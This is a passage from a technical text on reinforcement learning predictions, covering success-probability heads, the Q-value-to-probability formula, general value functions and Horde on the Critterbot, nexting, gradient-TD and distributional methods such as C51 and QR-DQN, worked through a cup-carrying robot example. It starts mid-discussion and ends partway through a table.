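Discounting keeps returns finite in tasks that never end, and it also makes learning more dependable. Dewanto and Gallagher explain that each full round of exact updates shrinks the largest error in a table of values by at least a factor of γ, so the values converge from any starting point. With γ = 1, that guarantee disappears. If the robot freezes forever in a state where the head predicts 0.7, the undiscounted TD target is the head's own prediction of 0.7, so updates never correct it, even though the true chance of success is zero. With γ = 0.95, the target is 0.665, and repeated updates bring the prediction down toward zero. An undiscounted head therefore needs training attempts that eventually end.

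Discounting also makes policy updates less noisy, because distant rewards, which depend on many chance events, count for less. However, it biases learning towards the near future. The thesis *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that deep reinforcement learning generally performs much more stably with γ below 1 than with γ = 1, even when the objective itself has no discounting.

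For these reasons, designers often choose γ for performance, without considering what the critic's output will mean. In *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent collected 40 rewards scattered around two centres. The best γ was 0.938 when the rewards lay close to the centres and 0.969 when they were more spread out. Changing γ from 0.938 to 0.969 would raise the discounted success value at C from 0.02 to 0.14.

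#### Rewarding speed on purpose

Sometimes the designer wants the agent to hurry. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which applies discounting to the reasoning of language models, proves that with γ close enough to 1, the best policy first maximises the probability of success and then minimises the number of steps to success. How close γ must be depends on the task. If the robot had to choose between a route through A, 20 steps from the table as before, and a more reliable route through C, 60 steps from the table, it would prefer the route through C only with γ above about 0.99. At 0.95, it would take the route through A, accepting a 60% chance of success to save 40 steps.

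*Z-1* (2026) deliberately mixes success and speed when training a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. It multiplies the score for a success by 0.998 for every action chunk (a short sequence of movements) before the task is complete. If the full score is 1, a success after 20 chunks scores 0.96 and a success after 100 scores 0.82. Failures keep their usual score.

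The method has no critic. It runs a group of attempts, usually eight, subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the group's spread. When every attempt succeeds, this division exaggerates small differences in speed. If four attempts finish after 20 chunks and four after 25, they score 0.961 and 0.951, which the division turns into +1 and −1, the same training signal that four successes and four failures would produce. *Z-1* avoids this by giving the slowest success in such a group a signal of 0 and each faster one its lead over the slowest.

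In a test on moving an object from a stove to a counter, this version's success rate rose faster than that of a version with the usual calculation, but the latter reduced the number of steps more. This is modest evidence because it covers only one task. The evaluation reports the plain success rate and plots the number of steps separately. A readout head trained on the decayed scores would combine the two into one number. For a robot that succeeds 90% of the time after 100 chunks, it would output 0.74.

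### Converting Q-values into "probabilities of success"

A designer who already has a discounted agent might hope to extract the success probability from its action values, or Q-values, without training anything else. Cruz and colleagues propose this as a third method, beside counting outcomes and learning a P-table. They start from an action that is certain to earn a final reward R after n steps of delay:

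Q = R × γⁿ, so n = log(Q/R) / log γ

This correctly recovers the delay when success is certain. They then turn the delay into a supposed probability:

P = ½ × log₁₀(Q/R) + 1

The result is clipped to the range from 0 to 1. For tasks with random moves, a further factor reduces it by the level of randomness.

The formula needs no extra memory or training and works with any method that learns Q-values, including a neural network that takes camera images as input. In the six-room task, its mean squared error against the counted success rates was between 0.0065 and 0.0095 without stray moves, and between 0.0045 and 0.0068 with them. In both versions it came closer to the counted rates than the P-table did.

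That agreement doesn't carry over to longer tasks. Cruz and colleagues chose the logarithm and its constants to fit the curves from their other two methods, so some agreement was expected. The robot can also reach the table in only three moves, so delay distorts the result very little. With γ = 0.9, a robot that never fails has a Q-value of 0.81 for its first move, which the formula converts to 95%.

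At γ = 0.9, the formula subtracts about 2.3 percentage points for each step of delay. It gives 77% for a certain success 10 steps away and 0% for one 44 or more steps away. The formula also distorts immediate chances. If the next action has a 50% chance of earning R and otherwise earns nothing, Q/R is 0.5 and the formula gives 85%. If failure instead earns −1, as in the six-room task, the same even chance has a Q-value of 0 and the formula gives 0%.

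The formula gives 67% for A, 92% for B and 31% for C when applied to the discounted cup values at γ = 0.95. The first two happen to be near the true 60% and 90%, so someone who tested only short attempts could conclude that the formula works.

#### Checking the published figures

*Evaluating Human-like Explanations for Robot Actions in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios* (Cruz, Young and colleagues, 2022) lists Q-values beside the probabilities that survey participants saw. The table compares some of these with the formula, using R = 1 for the six rooms and R = 3, the maximum total reward, for a task in which a robot arm sorts six objects.

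| Task and action | Q-value | Formula gives | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six rooms, move right | 0.621 | 89.7% | 89.7% |
| Six rooms, move left | 0.744 | 93.6% | 95.8% |
| Sorting, move right | 0.237 | 44.9% | 55.1% |
| Sorting, move left | 0.161 | 36.5% | 38.4% |
| Sorting, grab an object | 0.465 | 59.5% | 60.8% |

Only one row matches exactly. The 95.8% also appears in the original paper, which attributes it to the formula. No single value of R reproduces all three sorting figures.

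#### What shaping does to the conversion

The formula's starting assumption does not hold for the sorting task, because the arm also receives rewards before the task ends. It receives 0.4 for each of the first five objects it sorts correctly and 1 for completing the task. A wrongly sorted object gives a reward of −1 and ends the attempt, and each step after the eighteenth gives −0.01. The Q-value is therefore a sum of rewards with different delays and no longer has the form R × γⁿ.

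Suppose the arm sorts one object every three steps, with γ = 0.9. If it always sorts all six correctly, its first action has a Q-value of 1.12, and the formula gives 79%. If it always sorts five correctly and gets the last one wrong, the Q-value is 0.78 and the formula gives 71%. In the second case the arm never completes the task, yet its "probability of success" is only eight points lower, and higher than any of the reported sorting figures. The holding bonus in the cup example distorts the estimate even more. It raises the values at A, B and C above the success reward of 1, so with R = 1 the formula gives 100% for all three.

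The choice of R becomes arbitrary in tasks without a final reward. *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Introspection in a Non-episodic Task* (Ayala, Cruz and colleagues, 2021) applies the formula to Space Invaders, replacing R with the largest reward available in one step. It converts Q-values of 6.85 to 7.15 into probabilities of about 68%, which fits R = 30, the points for an alien in the top row. But a bonus ship is worth 200 points, and with R = 200 the same Q-values give probabilities of about 27%.

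The formula fails for negative Q-values, which have no logarithm. Schroeter, Cruz and Wermter (2022) ran into this problem with a simulated drone that searches for a mailbox, in *Introspection-based Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Episodic and Non-episodic Scenarios*. They rescaled the Q-values in each state so that the lowest one observed becomes 0 and the highest becomes almost R. The formula then gives 85% for any action halfway between the two, whatever its chance of success. They acknowledge that the method could still give high probabilities for an agent that failed to learn the task.

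### Predicting likelihood and delay separately

A more reliable approach is to train an undiscounted head for the probability of success and another head for the time to finish. The policy can keep its own discount factor. In the cup example, accurate heads would output 60% and 20 steps at A, 90% and 5 steps at B, and 90% and 60 steps at C. The time estimate would let the person waiting for the cup tell B from C.

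The time needs a precise definition, because a failed attempt has no time to success. One option is to train the time head only on successful attempts, so that it predicts the delay if the robot succeeds. TD learning can also do this with every attempt by learning m(s), the average of T × 1(success). Its target after a step from s to s′ is:

- 1 if the step ends the attempt in success
- 0 if the step ends the attempt in failure
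- p(s′) + m(s′) otherwise

Each step adds one to the duration of the attempts that will succeed, which is why p(s′) appears in the target. Dividing m by p gives the expected time to success. At C, m is 54 and p is 0.9, so this time is 60 steps. The division becomes unreliable when p is close to zero, so a display should then leave the time blank. *Learn the Task, Not the Schedule* (2026) similarly prints a dash in its results for the completion time where no attempt succeeded.

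The time head also has to adjust to changes in speed. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) points out that a slow but correct attempt has more time left than a fast one in the same state. If the robot starts moving at half speed, its chance of success may stay the same while the predicted number of steps becomes much too low.

Larchenko (2026), in *Learning to Fold*, used separate heads in a garment-folding robot that won the simulation round of a competition. One predicts whether the attempt will succeed, and another, trained only on successes, predicts what fraction of the attempt is complete. A third head combined success and time in a single number, but tests of it as a value function were inconclusive, and the final system did not use its output. Such combinations are common in robotics. For example, π*0.6 uses steps-to-completion values, and *ViVa* (2026) trains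 on the fraction of time remaining, plus 1 if the attempt fails. Each *ViVa* label shows whether the attempt succeeded, but averaging the labels loses that distinction. An average of 0.9 could mean a 40% risk of failure at the halfway point, or certain success with 90% of the time remaining.

Delay can still affect an undiscounted success head through the training data. Larchenko found that the success prediction dropped sharply just before the robot succeeded. Successful attempts stopped at once, while failing ones could stay in an almost-finished position for a long time and fill the data with failure labels. Suppose ten attempts reach such a position. Nine succeed after two camera frames each, and one stays stuck for 182 frames. Only 18 of the 200 frames have a success label, so a head that can't tell the frames apart learns to predict 9%, although a robot that has just arrived there has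 a 90% chance of success. To correct this, Larchenko gave the last 20 frames of each success 20 times the weight, which would raise the prediction in this example to 66%.

#### Heads at several discount factors

Learning the same success value at several discount factors can also recover the delay. Two discount factors are enough if every success from a state takes the same number of steps. At C, the values are 0.041 for γ = 0.95 and 0.492 for γ = 0.99, and only a 90% chance of success with 60 steps to go fits both. If the times vary, two values can give the wrong answer. For example, when half of the successes take 10 steps and half take 110, the same calculation gives a 66% chance and 17 steps, but the true chance is 90% and the average is 60 steps.

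Values at several discount factors are more informative than a value at one, and a single network can predict them all. Fedus and colleagues trained many sets of Q-values, each with its own γ, on a shared network and found that the extra predictions often improved the agent's play. *Gamma-Nets* (2019) makes γ an input, so a user can get the value at any discount factor. *Separating value functions across time-scales* (2019) learns the value at the smallest γ and then how much each larger γ adds. Raising γ from 0.95 to 0.99 adds 0.16 to the value at B and 0.45 at C, a sign that success from C comes late.

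Values at a range of discount factors show when reward is expected to arrive. These values form a Laplace transform of expected reward over time, and *Estimating scale-invariant future in continuous time* (2018) inverts it to obtain a timeline of expected reward, which becomes less precise further into the future. For the overall chance of success, a single head with γ = 1 is simpler because it learns that number directly.

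## General value functions and the Horde architecture

A person waiting for the cup may want to know whether and when it will arrive, and also whether the robot will drop it, overheat a motor, or run out of battery before it gets back to its charging dock. A general value function (GVF) turns questions like these into predictions that TD learning can handle. It works like an ordinary value function but adds up any signal the robot can measure, in place of reward.

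### Three choices that define a prediction

To define a GVF, a designer chooses:

- a cumulant c, which is the signal to add up
- a continuation γ(s), which takes the place of the discount factor and can differ from state to state
- a policy π, which is the behaviour that the prediction assumes

Suppose the robot goes from s to s₁, s₂ and so on, and receives the cumulant c₁ on arriving in s₁, c₂ on arriving in s₂, and so on. The GVF is then:

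V(s) = E[c₁ + γ(s₁)c₂ + γ(s₁)γ(s₂)c₃ + …]

E is the average over outcomes when the robot follows π. A continuation γ of 1 keeps the sum going at full weight, and a continuation of 0 ends it. After a step from s to s′, the TD target is c + γ(s′)V(s′). If the cumulant c is the reward and γ is constant, this is the ordinary critic's target.

Sutton, Modayil and colleagues (2011), in *Horde*, point out that the end of a prediction need not interrupt anything in the world. A runner's spouse may care about when the runner gets home for dinner, whenever the race itself ends. Predictions with different endings can therefore learn from the same run. (Their definition has a fourth choice, a final reward z for the moment when the prediction ends. A designer can get the same effect by adding (1 − γ(s′))z(s′) to the cumulant.)

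For the cup robot, assuming it makes ten decisions per second and follows its current policy, the choices could be:

| Question | Cumulant | Continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Will it complete the task? | 1 when the cup reaches the table, otherwise 0 | 1 until the cup is on the table or the floor, then 0 |
| Will it drop the cup before reaching the table? | 1 when the cup hits the floor, otherwise 0 | 1 until the cup is on the table or the floor, then 0 |
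| How much battery will it use before docking? | Percentage of charge used in the step | 1 until the robot docks, then 0 |
| How hot will the motor be over the next 8 seconds? | Motor temperature × 0.0125 | Always 0.9875 |

The first row is the success-probability head, and the second differs only in its cumulant. Since every attempt ends on the table or the floor, the chance of a drop is 40% at A and 10% at both B and C. The predictions of two separately trained heads should therefore add up to 100% at each state. If they predict 60% and 55%, at least one of them is wrong.

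The battery prediction also covers the trip to the dock after the cup has arrived. If a step uses 0.1% of the charge and the prediction for the next state is 12%, the target is 12.1%. Like the undiscounted success head, this prediction needs training runs that end, in this case at the dock.

### Turning sums into ordinary units

The motor question needs a time horizon. Feldmaier, Meyer and colleagues (2016), in *Monitoring and Prediction in Smart Energy Systems via Multi-timescale Nexting*, give the usual rule for a horizon of τ steps:

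γ = 1 − 1/τ

Eight seconds at ten steps per second is 80 steps, so γ is 1 − 1/80, or 0.9875. If the motor stays at 50 °C, the discounted sum is 50/(1 − γ), or 4,000, which can't be read directly as a temperature. Multiplying the cumulant by 1 − γ, which is 0.0125 here, brings the prediction back to 50. The weights on future readings become 0.0125, 0.0125γ, 0.0125γ² and so on. These add up to 1, so the prediction is a weighted average in the sensor's own units.

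The label "over the next 8 seconds" is only approximate, because about 37% of the weight falls later than that. If the motor will stay at 50 °C for 8 seconds and then jump to 90 °C and stay there, the prediction is already about 65 °C. Averaging also hides short peaks. A one-second spike from 50 °C to 90 °C raises the prediction by less than 5 degrees, even if the spike comes immediately. For detecting overheating, it is better to predict the chance that the temperature will pass a limit, using a cumulant of 1 when it does and a continuation that then drops to 0.

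Predictions about events have the same soft time horizon. *General Value Function Networks* (Schlegel, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent in a grid world that can see only the colour directly in front of it. To predict whether the agent will see red within about 10 steps, the paper sets the continuation to 0.9 until red appears. But if the agent is certain to first see red on the tenth step, the prediction is 0.9⁹, or 39%. If the continuation stays constant after red appears, the prediction counts repeated sightings and is no longer a probability.

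Multiplying by 1 − γ makes sense only when the reader wants an average and γ is constant. The battery prediction should stay a sum because its reader wants the total.

### Horde: many learners, one robot

Sutton and colleagues built Horde to learn many GVFs at once on a real robot called the Critterbot. This small wheeled machine has sensors for light, heat, sound, magnetic fields, nearby obstacles and the condition of its motors. Each GVF has its own learner, called a demon. All the demons receive the same stream of experience and the same numerical features describing the current situation.

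The features come from tile coding, which divides a sensor's range into intervals and gives a feature the value 1 if the current reading falls in its interval and 0 otherwise. Several overlapping sets of intervals represent the reading more finely. Each demon computes a learned weighted sum of the features, so adding a prediction means adding a set of weights and doesn't change the existing predictions. The computation per step doesn't grow as the robot gains experience. Sutton and colleagues ran thousands of demons in real time on laptops.

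One demon predicted how long the robot would take to reach an obstacle if it drove forward. Its cumulant was 1 at every step, and its continuation was 1 until the front proximity sensor passed a threshold. Each step lasted about 30 milliseconds, so a prediction of 100 meant about 3 seconds. The predictions matched the actual times well in the three ranges of sensor readings that the paper plots.

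Another demon predicted how long the wheels would take to stop. The robot was moved from carpet to the air and then to a wooden floor, and the prediction adapted each time. The demon had to relearn because its only input was wheel speed, which didn't identify the surface. A person relying on the prediction would have seen the wrong stopping time for a while after each change, when they most needed an accurate one.

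One demon's prediction can also serve as another's cumulant. For example, one demon might learn the chance of bumping into something within a few seconds, and a second might use that prediction to predict whether the robot will be near an obstacle at the end of a wall. Schlegel and colleagues prove that exact updates of such a network converge to a single solution if no prediction depends on itself through a loop and some further conditions hold. They also give an example in which two predictions serve as each other's cumulants and their values diverge.

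### Learning about a policy the robot is not following

The obstacle prediction assumes that the robot keeps driving forward, but the robot in the experiment also reversed and rested. The robot can still learn the prediction through off-policy learning, which uses actions chosen by one policy, the behaviour policy, to learn about another, the target policy. An operator could then see how long the robot would take to stop if it braked now, without making it brake.

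Learning in parallel also needs less experience. Demons can learn their own policies, and eight of them learned together from 100,000 steps of random spinning, each learning to turn the robot to maximise a different sensor reading. Learning such policies one at a time took about 25,000 steps each, or about 200,000 for all eight.

#### Correcting for the robot's choices

The learner weights each step by the ratio of the two policies' probabilities for the action taken:

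ρ = π(a|s) / b(a|s)

Here π is the target policy and b is the behaviour policy. *Scaling Life-long Off-policy Learning* (White, Modayil and Sutton, 2012) used a robot with five actions. At each step, the robot picked an action at random with probability 0.5 and otherwise repeated its last action. If it was already driving forward, it continued with probability 0.6, so for the target policy "always drive forward" the ratio was 1/0.6, or about 1.7. If it had been doing something else, it switched to driving forward with probability 0.1, and the ratio was 10. For any other action the ratio was 0, so that step did not update the prediction about driving forward.

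#### Why ordinary TD can diverge

The ratio corrects for how often the robot takes each action, but not for how often it visits each state. This can make ordinary TD diverge when states share weights.

Suppose the target action leads from state X to state Y, the episode then ends, and every cumulant is 0. The correct prediction is 0 in both states. The learner has one weight, w, and its only feature is twice as large at Y as at X, so it predicts w at X and 2w at Y. With γ = 0.99, the target at X is 0.99 × 2w, or 1.98w, so an update at X increases w. An update at Y, where the target is 0, decreases w by about four times as much.

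A robot that follows the target policy makes these updates in turn, and w shrinks to zero. But if the behaviour policy takes the target action at X only one time in ten, the ratio makes that update ten times as large. The robot reaches Y only once in those ten visits, so the increase at X outweighs the decrease at Y. With a learning rate of 0.01, w grows by about 5% for every ten visits to X and never stops growing.

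Divergence is a known weakness of the method. The thesis *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) notes that reinforcement learning can diverge even with simple linear predictors like the one it uses here.

#### What gradient-TD methods change

Ordinary TD treats the next prediction as a fixed target, although changing w changes that target too. Gradient-TD methods take this effect into account. They learn a second set of weights u, which estimates the TD error δ from the features. With x for the features before a step and x′ for those after it, the simplest version is:

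δ = c + γ(w·x′) − w·x

w ← w + αρ[δx − γ(u·x)x′]

u ← u + β[ρδx − (u·x)x]

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products, and α and β are learning rates. The new term, γ(u·x)x′, counteracts the rise in the next prediction. In the example with X and Y, once u has settled, w shrinks by about 2.5% for every ten visits to X instead of growing by 5%.

White and colleagues state that their version, GTD(λ), converges even with off-policy experience and shared features, and its computation per step grows linearly with the number of features. However, their earlier runs diverged when the learning rate α was larger or the learning rate β was smaller.

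The main test used 53 sensors, five target policies and three short time scales, giving 795 predictions. A laptop updated them in 45 milliseconds, within the robot's 100-millisecond step. To check the predictions, the robot regularly stopped learning and followed one of the five policies for five seconds. These checks took up half of the 7.3 hours. By the end, the average error was below the variance of the returns, so the predictions were better than always guessing each return's average. The longest time scale was half a second, so longer "what if" predictions remain untested.

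Such tests become impractical with many policies. For a run with 1,000 policies, White and colleagues instead estimated error from the learning process. Their estimate measures how much the learner could still improve with the features it has, so it can fall to zero while the predictions remain far from what actually happens.

### Nexting: 2,160 predictions at once

Psychologists use the word "nexting" for the way people and animals constantly predict what they are about to sense. Modayil, White and Sutton (2011) gave the Critterbot a version of this ability in *Multi-timescale Nexting in a Reinforcement Learning Robot*. The robot followed the walls of a two-metre square pen with a lamp on one side, completing a loop about every 40 seconds. It chose a random action 5% of the time.

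The cumulants were the readings of all 53 sensors and 487 randomly selected features. The program predicted each of these 540 signals at four time scales:

| Time scale | γ |
|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 0 |
| 0.5 seconds | 0.8 |
| 2 seconds | 0.95 |
| 8 seconds | 0.9875 |

The system made 2,160 predictions. Each had its own weights for the same 6,065 features, which came to about 13 million weights in total. At any moment, 457 of the features were active. The predictions were about the policy the robot was following, so ordinary TD(λ) could learn them. They all used a λ of 0.9 and the same learning rate. A full update took 55 milliseconds on a laptop and used 400 MB of memory.

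The predictions for one light sensor rose before the robot reached the lamp and fell before it left. Modayil and colleagues compared the 8-second prediction with the best offline fit, the set of weights that minimizes squared error over the whole recording. By the end of the recording, which lasted 3 hours and 20 minutes, the online predictions nearly matched the best fit. Most of the learning was complete within 30 minutes, though the predictions continued to improve.

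The features limit how accurate the best offline fit can be, so a prediction that matches it can still be inaccurate. Both sets of weights gave noisy predictions on individual loops, and the close match to the true returns appeared after averaging over 100 loops. The environment was also highly repetitive. When the robot stopped beside the lamp to cool its motors, the online predictions became poor and then recovered.

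The experiment also included a prediction similar to the battery question. Its cumulant was the power used by the three wheel motors, and its continuation was 0.95 until the light sensor reached its maximum, then 0.1. It predicted how much power the robot would use before it reached the light or about two seconds passed, whichever came first.

### Predicting sensors in a water-treatment plant

A drinking-water plant is a harder test because conditions change with the weather, the season and the state of the filters. In *GVFs in the real world*, Janjua, Shah and colleagues (2023) used data from a Canadian plant with 480 sensor channels, each recorded once a second. They replayed the recordings in order so that a neural network could predict and learn as it would in a working plant. The network did not control the plant.

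With γ = 0.99, the predictions had a horizon of about 100 seconds. The network correctly predicted a large rise in filter pressure during a maintenance clean but got its shape wrong. On five sensors, the GVF predictions had lower normalised errors than predictions of the single reading exactly 100 seconds later. Janjua and colleagues caution that the two errors are not directly comparable. A weighted average is smoother than a single reading, so it is probably easier to predict. TD has the practical advantage of updating after every reading, whereas the other method has to wait 100 seconds to check each prediction.

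The outputs were not in units that a plant operator would recognise. The program rescaled each sensor's readings to a range of 0 to 1 but did not rescale the discounted sums, so predictions of filter pressure between 50 and 60 appeared beside readings between 0.5 and 0.7. To show the predictions in the sensor's original units, a display would have to multiply them by 0.01 and then undo the sensor's rescaling.

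Continued learning mattered more over longer periods. In one test, a network trained on recordings from November made predictions for the first week of December. A frozen copy and a copy that kept learning both started far from the correct values, but only the copy that kept learning became accurate. An operator using the frozen copy would have seen predictions that still reflected November's water conditions.

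The learning rate determines how quickly the predictions adapt, and engineers have to choose it before they see the new conditions. *Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL* (Coblin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares learning rates for predicting filter pressure, water temperature and cloudiness at a plant in Drayton Valley, Alberta. The comparison uses a simulator of the plant that generates new sensor sequences by jumping between similar moments in old recordings.

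The stand-in generally ranked the learning rates correctly when the network started from scratch, but it did less well when the network had already trained on six months of data. Very low learning rates worked well on recordings that began a week after training, but worse on recordings from later months, when the network had more to relearn. The stand-in reflected the general need to adapt but could not reproduce the changes in a particular period, so the learning rate it recommends might be too low or too high for the actual conditions at the plant.

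### Can an accurate prediction be useless?

Sutton and colleagues judge a GVF by its accuracy. The true value function is the exact answer to a question about the future, and a learned prediction is true to the extent that it matches that answer. Kearney, Koop and Pilarski object in *What's a Good Prediction?* (2020) that a lower error doesn't make a prediction more informative.

One example uses a signal that switches between 0 and 1. One predictor rises before the signal rises and falls before it falls. Another copies a past value of the signal and has the lower total error, but it would be worthless for a collision warning because it always reacts too late.

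For example, suppose the signal turns on for ten steps in every hundred, and the target is a weighted average of its future values with γ = 0.3. A program that repeats the latest reading is badly wrong around the two switches and almost perfect elsewhere, so its squared errors add up to about 2.2 per cycle. The total is 4 for a program that anticipates both switches but is off by 0.2 at every step.

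Kearney and colleagues then tested the idea in a simple Minecraft world. An agent in a walled pen had to predict whether it would touch something if it reached out. One learner used features from the agent's camera image. The other had a single feature that was always 1, so it could only follow the touch sensor after contact. The second learner scored better on the error measure, but further predictions that used its output as their cumulant were badly wrong. The agent predicted a wall on its left even as it turned away from that wall.

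The Minecraft result is weaker evidence against accuracy than it first appears. Its error measure estimated learning progress, like the one White and colleagues used for their 1,000 policies, and Kearney and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't imply accuracy. A learner with one constant feature can do well on this measure because it has so little to learn. When they compared the predictions with what was actually there, the learner with the camera was more accurate. The switching signal is stronger evidence because its errors are measured against actual returns, but they call that example contrived.

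A defender of accuracy can reply that the problem is averaging errors over every moment. An engineer could measure errors separately in the seconds before a collision, where the late predictor would do very badly. White and colleagues and Janjua and colleagues compare their errors with the variance of the returns, so a good score means doing better than guessing the average. For a slowly changing signal such as water temperature, repeating the latest reading would also beat that guess. Using the latest reading as the baseline would be a stricter test, and a prediction is worth displaying beside a sensor only if it passes.

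Kearney and colleagues propose examining the learner's weights and learning rates instead. Their method gives each feature its own learning rate, which shrinks as the feature's weight settles. To score a prediction, they divide the size of each weight by its learning rate. A high score means the prediction relies on stable, relevant features. In the Minecraft test, the score separated the good touch predictions from the bad ones, which the learning rates alone had failed to do for the basic touch prediction. The evidence comes from one small world, in which one of the learners had deliberately inadequate features. The score also concerns how well a prediction suits its question, so a prediction can score highly even if no operator needs the answer.

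### Choosing which questions to ask

The nexting robot made 2,160 predictions ten times a second, more than anyone could read. White and colleagues note that combining policies, sensors and time scales easily yields millions of possible questions. Schlegel and colleagues call the choice among them the discovery problem and leave most of it to future work. *When is a Prediction Knowledge?* (2019) observes that little is known about how a system could choose without a designer's help. Engineers chose the predictions by hand in the working applications it cites, such as artificial limbs and laser welding.

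Some methods choose the GVF questions automatically, but for the agent's benefit. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* describes a program with two loops. The inner loop learns the agent's policy and the answers to a set of GVF questions, and the outer loop adjusts the questions so that the agent earns more reward. *Self-Supervised Auxiliary Task Discovery for Stable Reinforcement Learning in Stock Trading* (2026) applies this approach to trading. The outer loop does not select for questions that a person could put into words. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* found that even random cumulants can help an agent learn in Atari games, so a prediction's usefulness to the agent does not show that people will understand it.

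Feldmaier and colleagues designed a nexting display for the operators of heating systems. In a simulated one-room house, it predicted the indoor temperature about 50 minutes ahead and marked the peaks in that prediction as the moments when the heater would switch off. The predictions became reliable after about 100 hours of data. The operator would see one familiar quantity and an event that might call for action, while the thermostat would still control the heating. The researchers warn that using the predictions to control the heating directly could be risky.

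For the cup robot, someone could use the predicted chance of a drop to decide when to step in, and the battery prediction to decide when to send the robot to its dock. But a hand-picked display covers only the problems its designer thought of. If the robot spills half the coffee on the way, the predicted chance of success can stay at 90% and the chance of a drop at 10%. The spill will appear on the display only if someone has added a GVF whose cumulant is the amount of liquid lost, and a sensor that can measure it.

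## Predicting the whole distribution of outcomes

A general value function predicts an average, which can hide the outcome that matters most. Suppose the robot's trip to its charging dock uses 10% of the battery nine times out of ten, and 40% the other time because of a detour. The average is 13%, so a robot with 20% left looks safe, but it will run out of power on one trip in ten. Distributional reinforcement learning predicts the return distribution (how likely each possible return is), so a person could read the 10% risk directly.

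### The distributional Bellman equation

An ordinary value equals the average of the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, keep the same rule but don't take the average:

distribution of Z(s) = distribution of R + γZ(S′)

Here Z(s) is the return from state s, R is the next reward and S′ is the next state. All three can vary between attempts.

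To work out the right-hand side, a program multiplies every possible return from the next state by γ, adds the reward, and mixes the results according to how likely each next state is. Suppose A leads equally often to a state with a 70% chance of success and to one with a 50% chance. With γ = 1 and a reward of 1 for success, the return from the first state is 0 with 30% probability and 1 with 70%, and the return from the second is 0 or 1 with 50% probability each. Mixing the two equally gives the correct distribution for A, with 40% at 0 and 60% at 1.

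The number of possible returns can multiply at every step, so the program has to compress the distribution. It can fix a set of returns and learn their probabilities, or fix the probabilities and learn the returns.

### Fixed bins: C51

Bellemare and colleagues tested an algorithm called C51 on Atari games. Its network outputs a probability for each of 51 evenly spaced returns from −10 to 10, here called bins.

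A smaller example has bins at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, a reward of 1 for success and γ = 0.95. The robot takes a step, receives no reward and reaches a state whose prediction is 40% at 0 and 60% at 1. The update works like this:

1. Multiply the returns by 0.95. The 0 stays where it is and the 1 becomes 0.95.
2. Add the reward, which is 0 here.
3. Move everything back onto the bins. The return of 0.95 is four fifths of the way from 0.75 to 1, so four fifths of its 60% goes to the bin at 1 and one fifth to the bin at 0.75.
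4. Train the prediction for the earlier state towards the result, using cross-entropy.

The target is therefore 40% at 0, 12% at 0.75 and 48% at 1. Its mean is 0.57, exactly 0.95 times the old mean of 0.6. *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) points out that the third step, projection, preserves the mean if no return falls outside the range of the bins. But projection has already spread one possible return over two bins.

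### Quantiles: QR-DQN

*Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (Dabney, Rowland and colleagues, 2017) fixes the probabilities instead. Its network outputs N returns, each representing an equal share of attempts. With N = 5, these are the 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% quantiles. One attempt in ten has a return below the 10% quantile.

To update a quantile θ at level τ, the program draws a possible return z′ from the prediction for the next state and compares θ with the target r + γz′:

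- if the target is below θ, lower θ by α(1 − τ)
- otherwise, raise θ by ατ

Suppose the 10% quantile is 0.30 and α is 0.1. A target of 0.57 raises it by 0.01 to 0.31, and a target of 0.19 lowers it by 0.09 to 0.21. The size of each step doesn't depend on how far the target is from the quantile. The quantile stops drifting when nine targets land above it for every one below, because nine rises of 0.01 cancel one fall of 0.09.

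This method needs no preset range or projection, but it can miss rare outcomes. With five quantiles, the lowest is the 10% quantile, so if the chance of failure is 5%, all five equal the return for success. QR-DQN, the game-playing agent built on this method, uses 200 quantiles, the lowest of which is the 0.25% quantile.

The best-scoring version of QR-DQN is a poor choice for displaying success. It smooths the loss by squaring any error smaller than 1. If returns lie between 0 and 1, this affects every error, and the outputs are no longer quantiles. For an undiscounted 60% chance of success, the true 10% quantile is 0 and the true median is 1, but the smoothed head would learn 0.14 and 0.6. A designer who wants real quantiles would need to switch the smoothing off.

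Designers mostly adopt distributional methods because agents learn better with them. Across 57 Atari games, Dabney and colleagues report that DQN, a standard agent that predicts only mean returns, reached a median best score of 79% of the human level, compared with 178% for C51 and 211% for the smoothed QR-DQN. An agent may therefore already predict a return distribution that nobody has thought to display.

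### What a person can read from a distribution

The chance that the return passes a threshold is the total probability of the bins beyond it, or the share of quantiles beyond it. In the battery example, the robot has a 10% chance of needing more than the 20% it has left. A person could also read off a bad-case quantile. The 95% quantile of battery use is 40%, so an operator who wants to be 95% sure that the robot will reach the dock should send it back while it still has at least 40%. These readings are only as accurate as the predicted distribution, and an operator can check a quantile by counting how often real trips use more battery than it predicts.

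When a predicted return distribution has two separate humps, one often corresponds to success and the other to failure. Bellemare and colleagues give an example from Space Invaders in which three of the available actions fire the laser too early and eventually lead to losing the game. The predictions for those actions put substantial probability on a return of 0, while those for the safe actions do not. An ordinary value estimate would average the returns from losing and surviving into a return that never occurs.

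Humps in the predicted distribution can have causes other than failure. Dabney and colleagues trained a head on a small windy maze with a reward of 1 at the goal, γ = 0.99 and no way to fail. The returns formed several humps because wind and random moves sometimes sent the agent on a longer route. In Pong, C51 predicted two humps because the timing of the reward depended on parts of the game's memory that the agent couldn't see. A person has to check what returns a hump corresponds to before calling it failure.

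### When the mean is enough

With an undiscounted success reward, the return is either 0 or 1, so the mean determines the whole distribution. At C, for example, a mean of 0.9 implies a 90% probability of 1 and a 10% probability of 0. Showing the viewer all fifty-one bins would add no information.

### Separating failure from delay

With a discounted success reward, a failed attempt returns 0 and a success after T steps returns γᵀ. The mean blends the two, but the distribution keeps them apart. The probability at zero is the chance of failure, and the position z of the rest gives the delay:

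T = log z / log γ

This is the same logarithm that recovers the delay from a Q-value when success is certain. It works here even when success is uncertain, because it applies only to the successful attempts. With γ = 0.99, the cup states look like this:

| State | Mean | Probability at 0 | Position of the rest | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.491 | 40% | 0.818 | 20 |
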